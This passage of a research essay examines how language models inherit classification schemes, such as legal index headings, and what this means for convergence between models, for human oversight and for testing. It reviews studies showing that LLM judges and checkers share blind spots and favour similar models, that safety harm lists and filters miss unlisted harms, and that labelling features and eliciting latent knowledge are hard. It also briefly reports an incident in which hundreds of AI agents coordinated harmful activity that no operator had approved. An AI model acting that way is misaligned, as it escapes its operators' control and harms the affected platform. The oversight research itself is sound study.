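The original evidence for convergence was that more capable models had more similar representations. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that making a network wider or deeper can raise its similarity scores even when the models have no more in common. They corrected for this by shuffling which items correspond and calculating the scores that would arise by chance. Most of the apparent convergence in the overall arrangement of the representations then disappeared.

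After the correction, items still had some of the same close neighbours in different models. One can measure this overlap by listing the ten items nearest to each item in two models and counting how many appear on both lists. With 1,000 items, chance would give an overlap of about 1%. Gröger and colleagues found significant overlap even between models trained on different kinds of data, although the distances to the neighbours didn't match. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) likewise notes that the link between a model's performance and its similarity to other models is limited to this neighbour measure.

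This is decent evidence that different models share small groups, but weaker evidence that they share broad divisions of the kind a classification scheme's main headings impose. Two models could both place a sick dog closest to a sick cat and a sick horse, yet one could group all three with goods and the other with animals.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) also raises the philosophical objection that statistical similarity can't settle what a representation is about. A pattern that responds to dogs and also to wolves in poor light might represent dogs or the wider class of dog-like shapes. Two models could share that pattern because they make the same error, so even strong convergence wouldn't show that they had learned categories that exist in the world.

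### A shared world, shared sources or copying

Models might share categories because they describe the same world, because they learned from the same sources and adopted the categories used there, or because they learned from one another's output. More than one of these explanations could be true, but they lead to different predictions.

If models agree because their training data describes the same world, models trained on unrelated material should still agree, especially where there is a correct answer. This explanation fits the agreement that remains between image models and text models, but it poorly explains the models' shared favourites, such as the oak when they choose a tree. No fact makes the oak the correct choice, and people, who live in the same world, choose it much less often than the models do.

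If shared sources are responsible, equally accurate models trained on text that uses different schemes should group things differently. Wang and Suresh's tests provide weak evidence for this, since every model's default country changed with the language of the question. The rules don't depend on the language, so the training text is a more likely cause.

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, tried to find out when in training a model's favourite metaphors arise. They took a model that had only been through pretraining and taught it to answer requests, using about 1,000 examples. Thirty of these showed the format of a metaphor, but none was about the five topics they would test. The model still showed clear favourites for four of the five topics. When they added an example that compared time to a sandwich, the model still compared time to a river most often. The sandwich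 became common only after the example was repeated five to seven times.

The favourites therefore probably come largely from pretraining, but models don't just repeat common words. Parikh found only 14 of 96 categories in which the winning answer was a more common word than the models' other answers. Models asked for a vegetable hardly ever choose "potato", though it is a more common word than "carrot". Fortier and colleagues also found that frequency in the training text alone didn't predict the favourites, and they didn't trace the favourites to particular texts.

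Copying should produce shared quirks that neither the world nor older human writing can explain, and it should be weaker in models trained only on text from before chatbots. The word "serendipity" looks like such a quirk. A version of the open model OLMo never produced it in 199 attempts after pretraining, but gave it in 14% of answers after the first stage of post-training. That stage's examples included an artificial random-word tool, which returned "serendipity" more often than any other word. Parikh treats the link as a correlation, and two smaller open models that went through similar training didn't develop the same tendency.

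The best test would again be to train two models on text that follows different schemes, but this time with no model-written text in either training set. If their groupings still matched, the most likely reason would be that the groupings reflect the world. Researchers could then add text written by one model to the other's training data and measure how much closer the groupings became.

### When models learn from models

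Developers can add model-written text to training data on purpose, by using one model to write examples for another, or by accident, by collecting web pages that a chatbot wrote. This can make an already common grouping more common without any new evidence for it. Suppose lawyers ask a chatbot to draft their briefs, and it treats sick animals as defective goods. Once the lawyers file the briefs, the next model trained on them may be even less likely to treat the animals as anything else. This resembles the loop between West's index and court opinions, except that the text can return to the training data without a judge ever considering the case.

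Rare ideas are at most risk, for a simple reason. If an argument appears in a share $p$ of briefs, the chance that $n$ randomly generated briefs all lack it is

$$(1-p)^n.$$

If an argument appears in one brief in 1,000, there is about a 37% chance that it will be missing from 1,000 new briefs. If it is missing and the next model learns only from those briefs, no later generation can recover it from the data. Researchers call the general process "model collapse". Fortier and colleagues summarise earlier work as showing that models trained repeatedly on model-written text lose the rare parts of the original range and converge on similar output.

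The calculation assumes that the new text replaces the old. If developers keep the human-written briefs, the rare argument remains available but makes up a smaller share of the total. Law is better protected against this loss than most fields, because nobody will throw away the old court opinions.

There is evidence that what models say is narrow. Parikh cites work by Wright and colleagues in which all 27 models tested offered less varied knowledge than a web search. It is harder to show that model-written text caused this, or that the range keeps narrowing. Qiu and colleagues found that the distance between models changed significantly on 21 measures from 2024 to 2026, and increased on 14 of them. If models were simply absorbing one another's output, we would expect them to become more alike on most measures. Each model's similarity to itself did increase fairly consistently.

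Two versions of DeepSeek's V3 model show that narrowing can also be reversed. The developers trained one version on answers from a related reasoning model, which is a deliberate form of the loop. In the one-word survey, that version gave the same answer all eight times in 35 of 96 categories. A later version, built from the same starting point with different further training, did so in only seven and gave some of the least typical answers of any model tested. However, much of its variety came from looser sampling, and the gap narrowed when both versions had to give their most probable answer.

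### What a common scheme is good for

Some agreement between models is useful. If two chatbots use "implied warranty" in the same sense, a lawyer can start a memo with one and finish it with the other. Doctors in different hospitals can pool their records on depression because they use the same criteria. Kim and colleagues could compare 349 models only because all of them had answered the same questions and been graded against the same answer key.

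Sharing datasets and models also saves work. Bommasani and colleagues point out that a good dataset or model can serve thousands of projects, and that improving it benefits all of them. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier argument that applicants can gain on average from a shared algorithm even in hiring, where worries about monoculture are greatest. About the same number of people get jobs, but those the algorithm rates highly receive several offers and can choose between them.

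A common scheme would also help opposing lawyers whose research services turn up different precedents, because each side could at least find what the other had found.

Most of these benefits come from shared headings and definitions, while much of the harm in the hiring example comes from a shared ranking. Firms could all ask for CVs in the same format and still have their own recruiters read them. Language models make it hard to separate the two, because a model learns from the same text both what "warranty" means and which cases resemble each other.

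## What do inherited categories mean for human oversight?

In oversight, people, or other models acting for them, check a model's behaviour. Inherited categories can make this both easier and less reliable. If a chatbot sorts disputes as lawyers do, a lawyer can understand its advice on the mangy dog and will quickly spot a wrong deadline. But if both treat the dog only as goods, neither will mention the vet. A model with its own categories might notice what the lawyer misses, but the lawyer would find it harder to tell its insights from its mistakes.

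### What a shared blind spot costs

The following numbers are invented. A system and its checker each err on 10% of cases, and a mistake slips through when both err. If their errors are independent, that happens in 1% of cases. Now suppose both always fail on the same 5% of cases, perhaps those where a distinction missing from their common categories matters, and err independently on the rest. Each still errs on 10% of cases overall, so its error rate on the other 95% is 0.05/0.95. The share of mistakes that slip through is

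$$0.05+0.95\left(\frac{0.05}{0.95}\right)^2\approx 0.053,$$

or about 5.3%. That is five times as many as before, although neither the system nor the checker has become less accurate.

The usual remedies hardly help. Halving the checker's errors outside the shared 5% lowers the figure only to about 5.1%. Adding a second checker with the same blind spot lowers it to 5.0%, whereas a second independent checker would have cut the original 1% to 0.1%.

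Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a general formula for this. If the error rates are $p_1$ and $p_2$ and the correlation between the errors is $\rho$, then

$$P(\text{both err})=p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

The correlation in the invented example is about 0.47. Real models sometimes have correlations that high.

### When one model marks another's work

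Developers often use one language model to grade another, because people are slow and expensive. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, asked whether such judges give better marks to models that resemble them. Their measure of resemblance, CAPA, compares how often two models agree on multiple-choice questions with how often they would agree by chance:

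$$\kappa_p=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the probability that the two models pick the same option, using the probabilities that each assigns to the options. $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the same figure for two independent models that are equally accurate and spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. For example, if two models are each right 70% of the time on questions with four options, chance agreement is $0.7^2+0.3^2/3$, or 0.52. If they actually agree 64% of the time, CAPA is 0.12/0.48, or 0.25. (Tempting wrong options would probably push even unrelated models a little above zero.)

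Nine judges then marked other models' free-text answers to 8,707 hard questions, without an answer key. The more a model resembled the judge, the more of its answers the judge passed, with an average correlation of 0.84. After controlling for the models' accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. One large Qwen model passed 71% of a much smaller Qwen model's answers and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored 51% on the multiple-choice version and the smaller Qwen model 41%.

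Goel and colleagues compare this to job interviewers who prefer candidates like themselves, but it may happen simply because a judge without an answer key has to rely on its own knowledge. Such a judge will tend to pass a wrong answer that it would have given itself. Kim and colleagues found this pattern when they used one model's answers to mark the others. Every judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company or family. It also underrated more accurate models, because it couldn't give credit for a right answer to a question that it got wrong. This is a problem for anyone who hopes that a model with better categories will reveal what its checkers miss, because a checker of this kind would mark the model down for doing so.

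Researchers disagree about how much LLM judges favour answers because they wrote them. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) replaced a judge's bad answers with equally bad ones from another model. The judge often preferred those too, which on average accounted for about 90% of the apparent self-preference. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which studies medical answers, reports that self-preference remains after its controls, while *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that it disappears.

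In a related case, *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) compared four families of models, with no judge marking its own answers. Answers got 6.7 percentage points more support from the judge in their own family than from judges in other families. Similarity of style didn't explain the effect, but familiarity partly did. Judges found text from their own family easier to predict, and allowing for this reduced the estimated effect by 61%.

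Roytburg and colleagues' result removes much of the reason to think that judges favour their own answers, but it doesn't remove the concern about blind spots. If a judge can't recognise bad answers to the questions it fails on, whoever wrote them, it will miss the mistakes of a system that fails on the same questions.

### Are better models worse checks on each other?

Goel and colleagues also sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in the same band. More accurate models tended to make more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this trend, which was stronger among models tuned to follow instructions. The study has two important limits. It measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions, and it didn't change any model's similarity to see whether the judging changed too.

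A study of newer models points the same way. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had judges choose the better of two replies and compared their choices with trusted labels. They convert correlation into an equivalent number of independent judges,

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho},$$

where $n$ is the number of judges and $\bar\rho$ the average correlation between their errors. Ten judges built from small open models had an average correlation of 0.21, so they provided about as much independent information as 3.5 judges. Three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) were right about 92% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Together they were worth only 1.4 independent judges.

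Mistakes in the labels may again explain some of these shared errors. More independence also did not always lead to better decisions. A majority vote of the three leading models was right on 93.3% of pairs, compared with 91.5% for a mixed panel of eleven strong and weak models. On a second set of pairs, about the safety of replies, the three leading models were right on only 68.0%, slightly below the mixed panel's 71.3%. So a weaker but different checker seems most useful where the strong ones are unreliable.

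Buying the checker from another company is a common precaution. Gorbett and colleagues tested a version of this by having 15 open models from five families judge whether simple claims were true. They read each model's verdict from its internal state with a probe, a small classifier trained for the purpose. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of probe, that share rose slightly. Reading internal states instead of written answers helped more, cutting the share from 13.3% to 9.1%, but only because the probes were more accurate, since their errors were at least as correlated as those in the written answers.

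Choosing models for measured differences may work better than choosing them by brand. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how well two models' answers to the same open-ended prompts compress together, after accounting for the answers' length and mix of characters. Answers with a similar structure compress better together. Panels of five models that differed by this measure gave 11.4 wrong majority answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for equally capable panels. The gain is modest, but choosing the panel didn't require knowing the right answers.

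Some subjects may have few questions that every model gets wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found none among 130 graduate-level science questions put to 52 models, although about 5% of its mathematics problems were solved by none of the models tested. However, a correct answer from one of the models is useful only if the overseer can recognise it.

None of these studies shows that inherited categories cause the shared errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two different kinds of automated judge made errors in the same places. It lists several possible reasons, including overly literal reading, unstated conventions and similar training, but its data can't distinguish between them. Shared categories are another plausible reason, though none of the studies measured how the models divided their subject.

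Errors from a shared partition would also be especially hard to catch. Gorbett and colleagues propose a check that needs no answer key. They ask two models about a claim and its opposite, for example whether sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two and whether it is larger. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. But if both consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one, the check finds nothing. Depending on the dataset, it caught between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the models' written answers, after the researchers corrected for a tendency to say yes. Models that treat the dog purely as goods will probably do so consistently, so this check would miss their shared error.

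### What a list of harms leaves out

People who test chatbots for safety usually write a list of what counts as harm. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a test from the industry group MLCommons with 12 categories: violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, indiscriminate weapons, intellectual property, defamation, nonviolent crimes, hate, privacy, specialized advice and sexual content. Each of the test's two sets of prompts has 1,000 prompts per category, so a harm without a category gets no prompts of its own. Human annotators must also judge replies only by the written policy, whatever their personal views. This makes them more consistent, but they can't fail a reply for a harm the policy doesn't cover.

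Suppose a chatbot tells the buyer of the mangy dog to consult a lawyer and to leave the dog untreated until the seller has inspected it, because treatment would destroy the evidence. The dog suffers for three weeks. The category of violent crimes includes "unlawful violence toward animals", but waiting for an inspection isn't violence and may well be lawful. The nearest fit is specialized advice, which includes legal advice. Replies in that category pass if they have a suitable disclaimer, and annotators don't assess whether the advice is accurate. This reply would therefore most likely pass, unless an annotator flagged it for review because it was so hard to place.

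A test can also miss some forms of a harm that is on its list. AILuminate puts hacking under nonviolent crimes, but it tests only whether a single reply would help or encourage a person to do it. Tieman and Markou mention the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which hundreds of AI agents coordinated harmful activity that no operator had approved. A chatbot's perfect score on prompts about hacking would be little evidence of how it would behave as one of those agents. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that their test covers only chatbots and single exchanges, and they warn that no evaluation can guarantee safety.

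Content filters, which block harmful requests or replies, use similar lists, and their developers often borrow existing ones. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) takes its categories from a list called S-Eval, on the grounds that a new one could bring its own biases and inconsistencies. *ConsisGuard* (2026) uses the same list. *BELLS-O* (2026), a test for such filters, derived most of its 11 categories from a review of earlier lists. Borrowing saves work and makes results easier to compare, but if a filter and its test derive from the same list, the test may lack prompts for the same harms that the filter was not trained to detect.

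*Shieldstral* (2026) avoids some of this by using different lists of categories for training and testing. For sexual content, the training list groups items by how explicit they are, while the test list groups them by consent. A mild photograph shared without permission would rank low for explicitness but could still be a serious breach of consent, so a filter that had learned only to detect explicitness should score lower on the test.

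In *ProGuard*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) directly tested whether models recognise harms outside a given list. They removed half the categories from several lists, showed models harmful text and images, and asked whether each item fitted any of the remaining categories. They scored the answers by F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms into a number from 0 to 100. Two general models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini, scored between 15 and 57 on seven datasets, because they tended to force harms into the remaining categories. A smaller model that the researchers trained for the task scored between 57 and 68. These models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

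A filter can put a harm in the wrong category and still catch it. The same two general models did well on the simpler task of separating harmful from harmless text, with average scores of about 90. The damage is more likely to come later, when people read the filter's records. If the filter labels a new kind of fraud as "privacy", the weekly count for privacy goes up a little and nobody learns that the new fraud exists.

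There is also evidence that filters can handle unfamiliar categories. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a filter from the games company Roblox scored between 69.9% and 86.4% on four tests with kinds of harm that its training didn't explicitly cover. However, people had already identified those harms and written tests for them, so the result is weaker evidence about harms that nobody has listed.

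Putting a harm on the list doesn't ensure that filters detect it reliably either. In *Poly-Guard* (2025), filters had an average F1 score of 0.715 out of 1 for hate speech on Instagram but only 0.273 for identity misrepresentation, probably because developers had given much less attention to the second problem.

### Naming what is inside a model

Overseers might avoid some of these problems by looking inside the model, where a distinction may exist even if it never appears in an answer. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks a model's internal state into "features", patterns that are each active for some texts and inactive for most. The features are unnamed at first, and there are typically between 16,384 and 262,144 of them, according to *DECODE* (2026), so researchers usually have another language model name them.

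*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes the usual procedure. Researchers collect texts that activate a feature to different degrees, and a language model writes a short description of what the texts have in common. Researchers then test the description by having a model use it to predict how active the feature will be on each text. The better the predictions match the real activity, the higher the description scores.

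The first plausible description of a feature can be wrong. *SAEExplainer* (2026) reports a case in which an existing method had labelled a feature "third-person singular verbs". But when the researchers generated texts from that label, the feature stayed inactive. It was actually activated by the word "Hates" in film titles. "Hates" is a third-person singular verb, so the naming model had used an existing grammatical category that fitted the examples.

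Nobody has a list of correct feature names to compare with. *DECODE* notes that different naming models often give contradictory explanations of the same feature. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026), a critique of this kind of research, cites the view that such names are only hypotheses about which human concept a feature might match.

A label can also score well and still be wrong if the test texts share the namer's categories. Suppose a model's feature is active whenever people argue over something alive, and nearly all such arguments in the test texts are about sales of farm animals. The label "warranty claims on livestock" would predict the feature's activity very well. An overseer who read it would conclude that the model had a narrow version of an ordinary legal category, when the model was actually separating living things from goods, the distinction required for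 the advice about the mangy dog.

Researchers can also start from a concept and look for features that match it. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) points out that this depends on people's guesses about which concepts to look for. It therefore can't find groupings that nobody thought of, which is also a weakness of testing a model against West's headings.

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) proposes coining new words. It accepts that a long enough description in existing words may be able to express any concept, but objects that long descriptions are cumbersome and hard to combine. An overseer can easily handle a short description such as "birds that both swim and hunt", one of the unnamed groups that Xiong and Staab found, but can't keep a thousand paragraph-long definitions in mind while reading a model's records.

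### Translating between two ontologies

An overseer could have a perfect description of every feature and still not know which combination corresponds to "the dog is well". Ontology identification is the task of finding the things in a model's ontology that a person's words or goals refer to.

Peter de Blanc set out an early version of the problem in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). A programmer writes an ontology by hand and defines the agent's goals in terms of it. The agent later switches to an ontology that describes the world more accurately. If the goal was to keep dogs healthy and the new ontology contains only cells and chemicals, the agent has to work out what now counts as a dog. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. He offers a method for carrying the goals over, but describes it as ad hoc and suitable only for certain kinds of ontology.

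In 2021, Paul Christiano and colleagues framed the problem as one of answering questions, and called it "eliciting latent knowledge". They wanted to train a "reporter" to answer people's questions using the information in a model's internal state. But two very different reporters can do equally well in training, one that translates the internal state into human terms and one that predicts what a person would believe after looking at the evidence. Their answers match wherever the person is right, and those are the only cases in which the person can supply correct answers for training. Their answers differ where the person is mistaken, which is where overseers most need the translation.

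*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that a training method with no preference among reliably capable agents can't be certain to produce an honest one, even if every evaluation during training is correct. Developers therefore need some further reason to expect an honest agent, such as evidence that it is simpler to learn. The proof doesn't show that honesty is impossible or even unlikely. It assumes that the developers and the agent agree about which variables exist. When they don't agree, it may also be unclear what an honest answer would be to a question about something that "does not map to anything in your world model".

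Translation is easier if each human concept is a fixed weighted sum of the model's features. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) shows that, under this assumption, people can learn enough from a sufficiently varied set of cases they understand to settle the cases they don't.

The mangy dog shows why variety matters. Suppose a model has a feature $x$ for "matches the contract" and a feature $y$ for "is not suffering", and a person's idea of "in good condition" is

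$$a\,x+b\,y.$$

The person labels two kinds of sale: a healthy dog ($x=y=1$), which counts as in good condition, and a dog that turns out to be mangy ($x=y=0$), which doesn't. Any weights that add up to 1 fit both labels, so nobody can tell whether "good condition" is about the contract, the animal or a mixture. A dog that the seller openly described as sick would show which, because it matches the contract ($x=1$) without being healthy ($y=0$). But a person who has always thought of dogs as goods may not think to include that case.

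The hopeful reply is the natural abstraction hypothesis, developed by the researcher John Wentworth. It holds that the world favours certain concepts, so very different minds will tend to arrive at them. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) give a mathematical version in *Natural Latents*. They consider two agents that make the same predictions but explain them with different hidden variables, and ask when one agent's variable must be a function of the other's.

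A bent coin illustrates their conditions. Someone tosses it ten thousand times in the morning and ten thousand times in the afternoon. Either series alone is enough to work out the coin's bias almost exactly, and once the bias is known, the morning's results don't help predict the afternoon's. One agent explains the results by the bias, while a second uses some other hidden variable that also accounts for everything the two series have in common. Since both series carry information about the bias, the second agent's variable must contain it, so the first agent's concept can be translated into the second's. Wentworth and Lorell prove that such translation is guaranteed when conditions of this kind hold, and approximately guaranteed when they nearly hold. They also prove that no more general conditions would guarantee it without further assumptions.

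This is a good reason to expect that people and models can share a concept such as "dog", because a photograph of either half of the animal is usually enough to identify it. It is less clear that the theorem covers "merchantable", which depends partly on what courts count as an ordinary purpose. A model might still share that concept with lawyers because it learned from their writing, but then it could also have their blind spots.

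The theorem also assumes that both agents make the same predictions. That is reasonable for two people looking at the same coin, but overseers need the most help with models that predict things people can't. The theorem could still apply to whatever both can predict, though it guarantees nothing about the concepts behind the model's extra knowledge, such as a sign in the dog's coat that no vet has learned to look for.

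## How can inherited categories be tested for and changed?

Researchers can learn little from a finished chatbot about where its legal categories came from, because the index, the textbooks and the judges' writing mostly divide the law in the same way. To separate the influence of these sources, researchers could train several models on the same court opinions and vary only the headings.

### Same opinions, different headings

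The researchers would need a large set of opinions without editorial material, such as Harvard's, and four copies of one partly trained model. Each copy reads the same opinions in the same order. For the first copy, every opinion starts with a heading for its legal doctrine, as in West's scheme. For the second, the heading gives the thing people were fighting over, such as a dog or a car. The third copy gets no headings. The fourth gets the doctrine headings shuffled at random among the opinions, to check whether headings have an effect even when they carry no information. (The trial judge in the ROSS case held that the Key Number System was original, so without a licence the researchers would have to write their own doctrine scheme.)

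The headings should be codes, such as T41, that show only which opinions belong together. If a heading were "Sales", a model might connect it with any test question that contains "sold", and the experimenters would be measuring vocabulary.

Each model then learns a new rule about one dispute, for example that a court made the parties in a case over a sick dog file a green form. The training sentences state this in many different ways, without headings. Finally, the experimenters compare how probable each model finds the same requirement in two other disputes:

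$$R=\frac{p(\text{green form}\mid\text{faulty car})}{p(\text{green form}\mid\text{dog bite})}.$$

A higher $R$ means more grouping by doctrine, and a lower $R$ means more grouping by object. The rule is deliberately arbitrary. A nine-day deadline for complaints would be a poor choice, because it suits any sale, with or without an index. Sobotka and colleagues, whose experiment with invented words is the model for this one, acknowledge that in real categories it matters which property is extended. The experimenters would therefore need to teach many rules from many starting cases and average the results.

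With invented values of $R$, the outcome might follow one of three patterns:

| Headings in training | Headings change the grouping | Headings have no effect | Doctrine grouping was already there |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| By doctrine | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| By object | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Shuffled | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The first pattern would support inheritance, since the opinions are identical and the grouping still follows the headings. The second would count against it, as long as the models had learned the new rule and could predict the right heading for an opinion they hadn't seen. Testing a model that never learned the headings can't show whether they matter.

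In the third pattern, headings can change a model's grouping, but doctrine headings add nothing to what the model already has. This might mean that West's index is redundant, or that the index influenced the judges and the model learned its grouping from their prose. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Allowing for the judges' own categories

The model without headings is the main control, because its $R$ reflects whatever grouping comes from the prose and from earlier training. Comparing the models also cancels out accidents of wording, such as forms being mentioned more often near cars than near dogs.

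The experimenters could also choose disputes for which the prose favours neither grouping, by counting how often words from the two disputes appear in the same opinions. Mun and colleagues did a similar count for categories and their features, and found that frequent co-occurrence was associated with better learning only in larger models. This precaution therefore probably matters most with a large model.

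The starting model should have been trained on as little legal text as possible. Learning the object scheme would be harder for a model that already groups cases by doctrine, judging by the interference between conflicting taxonomies that Sobotka and colleagues found. The experimenters should also vary how many opinions have headings, because finding no effect at one level may only mean that too few opinions had them.

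Even a clear success would show only that categories can reach a model by the most direct route, from explicit headings. Testing the route through lawyers' writing would take a second stage. Two groups of lawyers would write briefs on the same problems, one using an index organized by doctrine and the other an index organized by object. The researchers would remove any headings from the briefs, train one model on each set, and run the same test. This would be expensive, since a model needs far more briefs than a few dozen volunteers can write. Language models could write them more cheaply, but the briefs would then reflect those models' own categories.

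### Cheaper tests on finished models

Psychologists sometimes give people a stack of cards and ask them to sort it into as many piles as they like. A researcher could ask a chatbot to sort short summaries of disputes in the same way, without naming any categories. The score is the share of pairs on which the chatbot and a given scheme agree, either by putting both cases together or by keeping them apart. Four disputes, over a sick dog, a faulty car, a dog bite and a car injury, make six pairs. A chatbot that sorts by doctrine agrees with the doctrine scheme on all six, but it also agrees with the object scheme on two, so the score must be compared with the agreement expected by chance.

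Free sorting can also reveal groups that match no existing heading. *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (2026) prompts a model to invent words for shapes and arrangements that recur in a set of pictures, so that a partner can identify each picture from a short description. Researchers could do the same with disputes. But people rarely ask a chatbot to sort things, so it may respond with a textbook classification that it doesn't use when someone asks for help with a dispute about a dog.

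A question that doesn't suggest a category is closer to ordinary use. To test which country a model assumes by default, Wang and Suresh removed the names of countries, statutes and agencies from each prompt. A person coded the answers, because a language model might share the defaults under study, and a second person coded 150 of them as a check. For the dog, the question might be "I got a dog last week and it has mange. What are my options?" Coders would record whether the answer treats the dog as goods, as an animal, or as both.

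This shows what users get by default, but not what the model can do. If the answer covers only the refund, the researcher should ask whether anything else matters. If the chatbot then mentions the vet, it could draw the distinction but left it out of its first answer. The results also depend on which questions the researchers choose, and Wang and Suresh warn that their prompts are not a representative sample of what people ask.

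One can test generalisation by stating the green-form rule in the prompt and asking where else it applies. A 2024 study cited by Sobotka and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 this way, using ordinary categories, and found broadly human-like patterns. The weakness of this test is that a model can reason its way to the answer a lawyer would give. Comparing distances between representations, as in the study of mental-health communities, avoids this problem but doesn't show whether the model uses those distances. None of these simpler tests can show where a grouping came from.

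### Changing the prompt or the training text

The quickest remedy is to put a different classification scheme in the prompt, which can override the usual grouping, at least in large models. This works less well where a model already has a fixed way of classifying something. *KoAGE* (2026) asked models how new Korean words had been formed, with and without a definition. The definition raised accuracy by 10.8 percentage points for words coined after the models' training data ended, but by only 3.3 points for older words. With definitions, the models were more accurate on the newer words than on the older ones, so the smaller gain can't be explained by a lack of room for improvement.

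Whether a model can apply a scheme from its name alone depends on how familiar the name is. In *Skill Neologisms*, Berthon, Astorga and van der Schaar (2026) gave open models three worked examples of a logical operation on three-bit strings. Adding the operation's name helped more than adding a description for XOR, which gives 1 when two bits differ, but neither helped for XNOR, which gives 1 when they match. "XOR" is about 15 times as common as "XNOR" in recent text. A lawyer can therefore probably get a warranty analysis by naming it, but may need to give several worked cases to get an analysis under an obscure treatise's heading.

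A chatbot could also ask the user which frame applies. Wang and Suresh recommend asking for the user's location when it matters, or stating which country's rules the answer covers. They cite a report of accountants in Canada correcting AI-generated tax advice based on American rules, a mistake that one question might have prevented. They don't test whether asking works. Asking seems most promising for countries, because users know where they live. Few people could say whether they want their dog treated as goods or as an animal, so a chatbot would do better to ask about a fact, such as whether the dog has seen a vet. However, a chatbot will only ask if it already makes the distinction.

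Varied training text is a weaker remedy. It helped a little in Mun and colleagues' experiment, but they varied how the text expressed a category, not how it divided the field into categories. A model could still learn that dogs are goods from a thousand lively, realistic cases about defective goods in which some of the goods are dogs.

One way to change the division itself is to label the same items under several schemes. In the earlier four-dispute example, nine in ten writers grouped cases by doctrine, which gave the doctrine division an eigenvalue of 1.8 and the object division 0.2. Suppose we add 29 writers who group only by object for every 100 original writers. The share who group by doctrine falls to about 70%, and the eigenvalues become 1.4 and 0.6. The object division is now three times as strong as before, but still weaker than the doctrine division.

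This calculation is about a toy model, so it would be worth adding a fifth copy to the experiment, with both headings on every opinion. That model might use each grouping where it fits, or blur the two. Double labelling also costs roughly twice as much, and it can't help with a distinction that neither scheme makes.

### What happened when ImageNet deleted its labels

ImageNet, a collection of 14 million photographs, has been central to research on image recognition. Its 21,841 categories, including 2,832 kinds of person, come from WordNet. In *Towards Fairer Datasets*, Yang, Qinami and colleagues (2019) reviewed the person categories in two steps. Twelve graduate students first flagged those that were offensive or could cause offence if misapplied. The Art Newspaper (2019) reports that 438 were offensive in any context and 1,155 were offensive depending on context. Online workers then rated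 each remaining category from 1 to 5 for how easily it brings an image to mind, and the researchers recommended against training on any that scored below 4, such as "vegetarian".

| | Categories | Images |
|---|---|---|
| All kinds of person | 2,832 | 1,177,284 |
| Flagged as unsafe | 1,593 | 600,040 |
| Safe, but hard to picture | 1,081 | 443,547 |
| Left | 158 | 133,697 |

ImageNet later reported removing 2,702 categories, slightly more than the 2,674 in the table's two middle rows.

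The deletions were justified, since nobody needs software that guesses from a photograph whether a person is an orphan or a Zen Buddhist. But they didn't provide better labels for the photographs in the deleted categories, which made up nearly nine in ten of those filed under "person". They also didn't change the photographs in the remaining categories. The photographs under "mother" still mostly show women holding children, because those are the pictures that search engines return.

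The revision also kept WordNet's way of dividing people into categories. WordNet has one category for a man who has recently married and another for a man taking part in his own wedding. A classifier that Yang and colleagues trained correctly identified only 40% of the first group, mainly because it confused them with the second. Neither label is offensive, so a search for offensive labels won't find the problem.

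Most researchers had never used the deleted categories. They worked with a subset of 1,000 categories, only three of which were kinds of person: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player. That subset stayed available when ImageNet suspended downloads of the full collection in January 2019. Copies already downloaded and models already trained kept the old labels.

### Renaming a heading and splitting it

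In 2014, students and librarians at Dartmouth College asked the Library of Congress to stop using the subject heading "Illegal aliens". The Library agreed in 2016 to replace it with "Noncitizens" and "Unauthorized immigration", a change that would have affected about 6,900 catalogue records, according to Roll Call's *Library of Congress to Stop Using Term ‘Illegal Aliens’* (2016). Republicans in Congress objected, and the Library didn't go ahead. Over the next five years, hundreds of libraries changed the heading in their own catalogues, as Baron, Fox and Gross (2024) describe in *Did Libraries 'Change the Subject'?*

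The Library replaced the heading in 2021, according to the American Library Association's *ALA Welcomes Removal of Offensive ‘Illegal aliens’ Subject Headings* (2021). This time it chose "Noncitizens" and "Illegal immigration", which disappointed many who had campaigned to drop the word "illegal".

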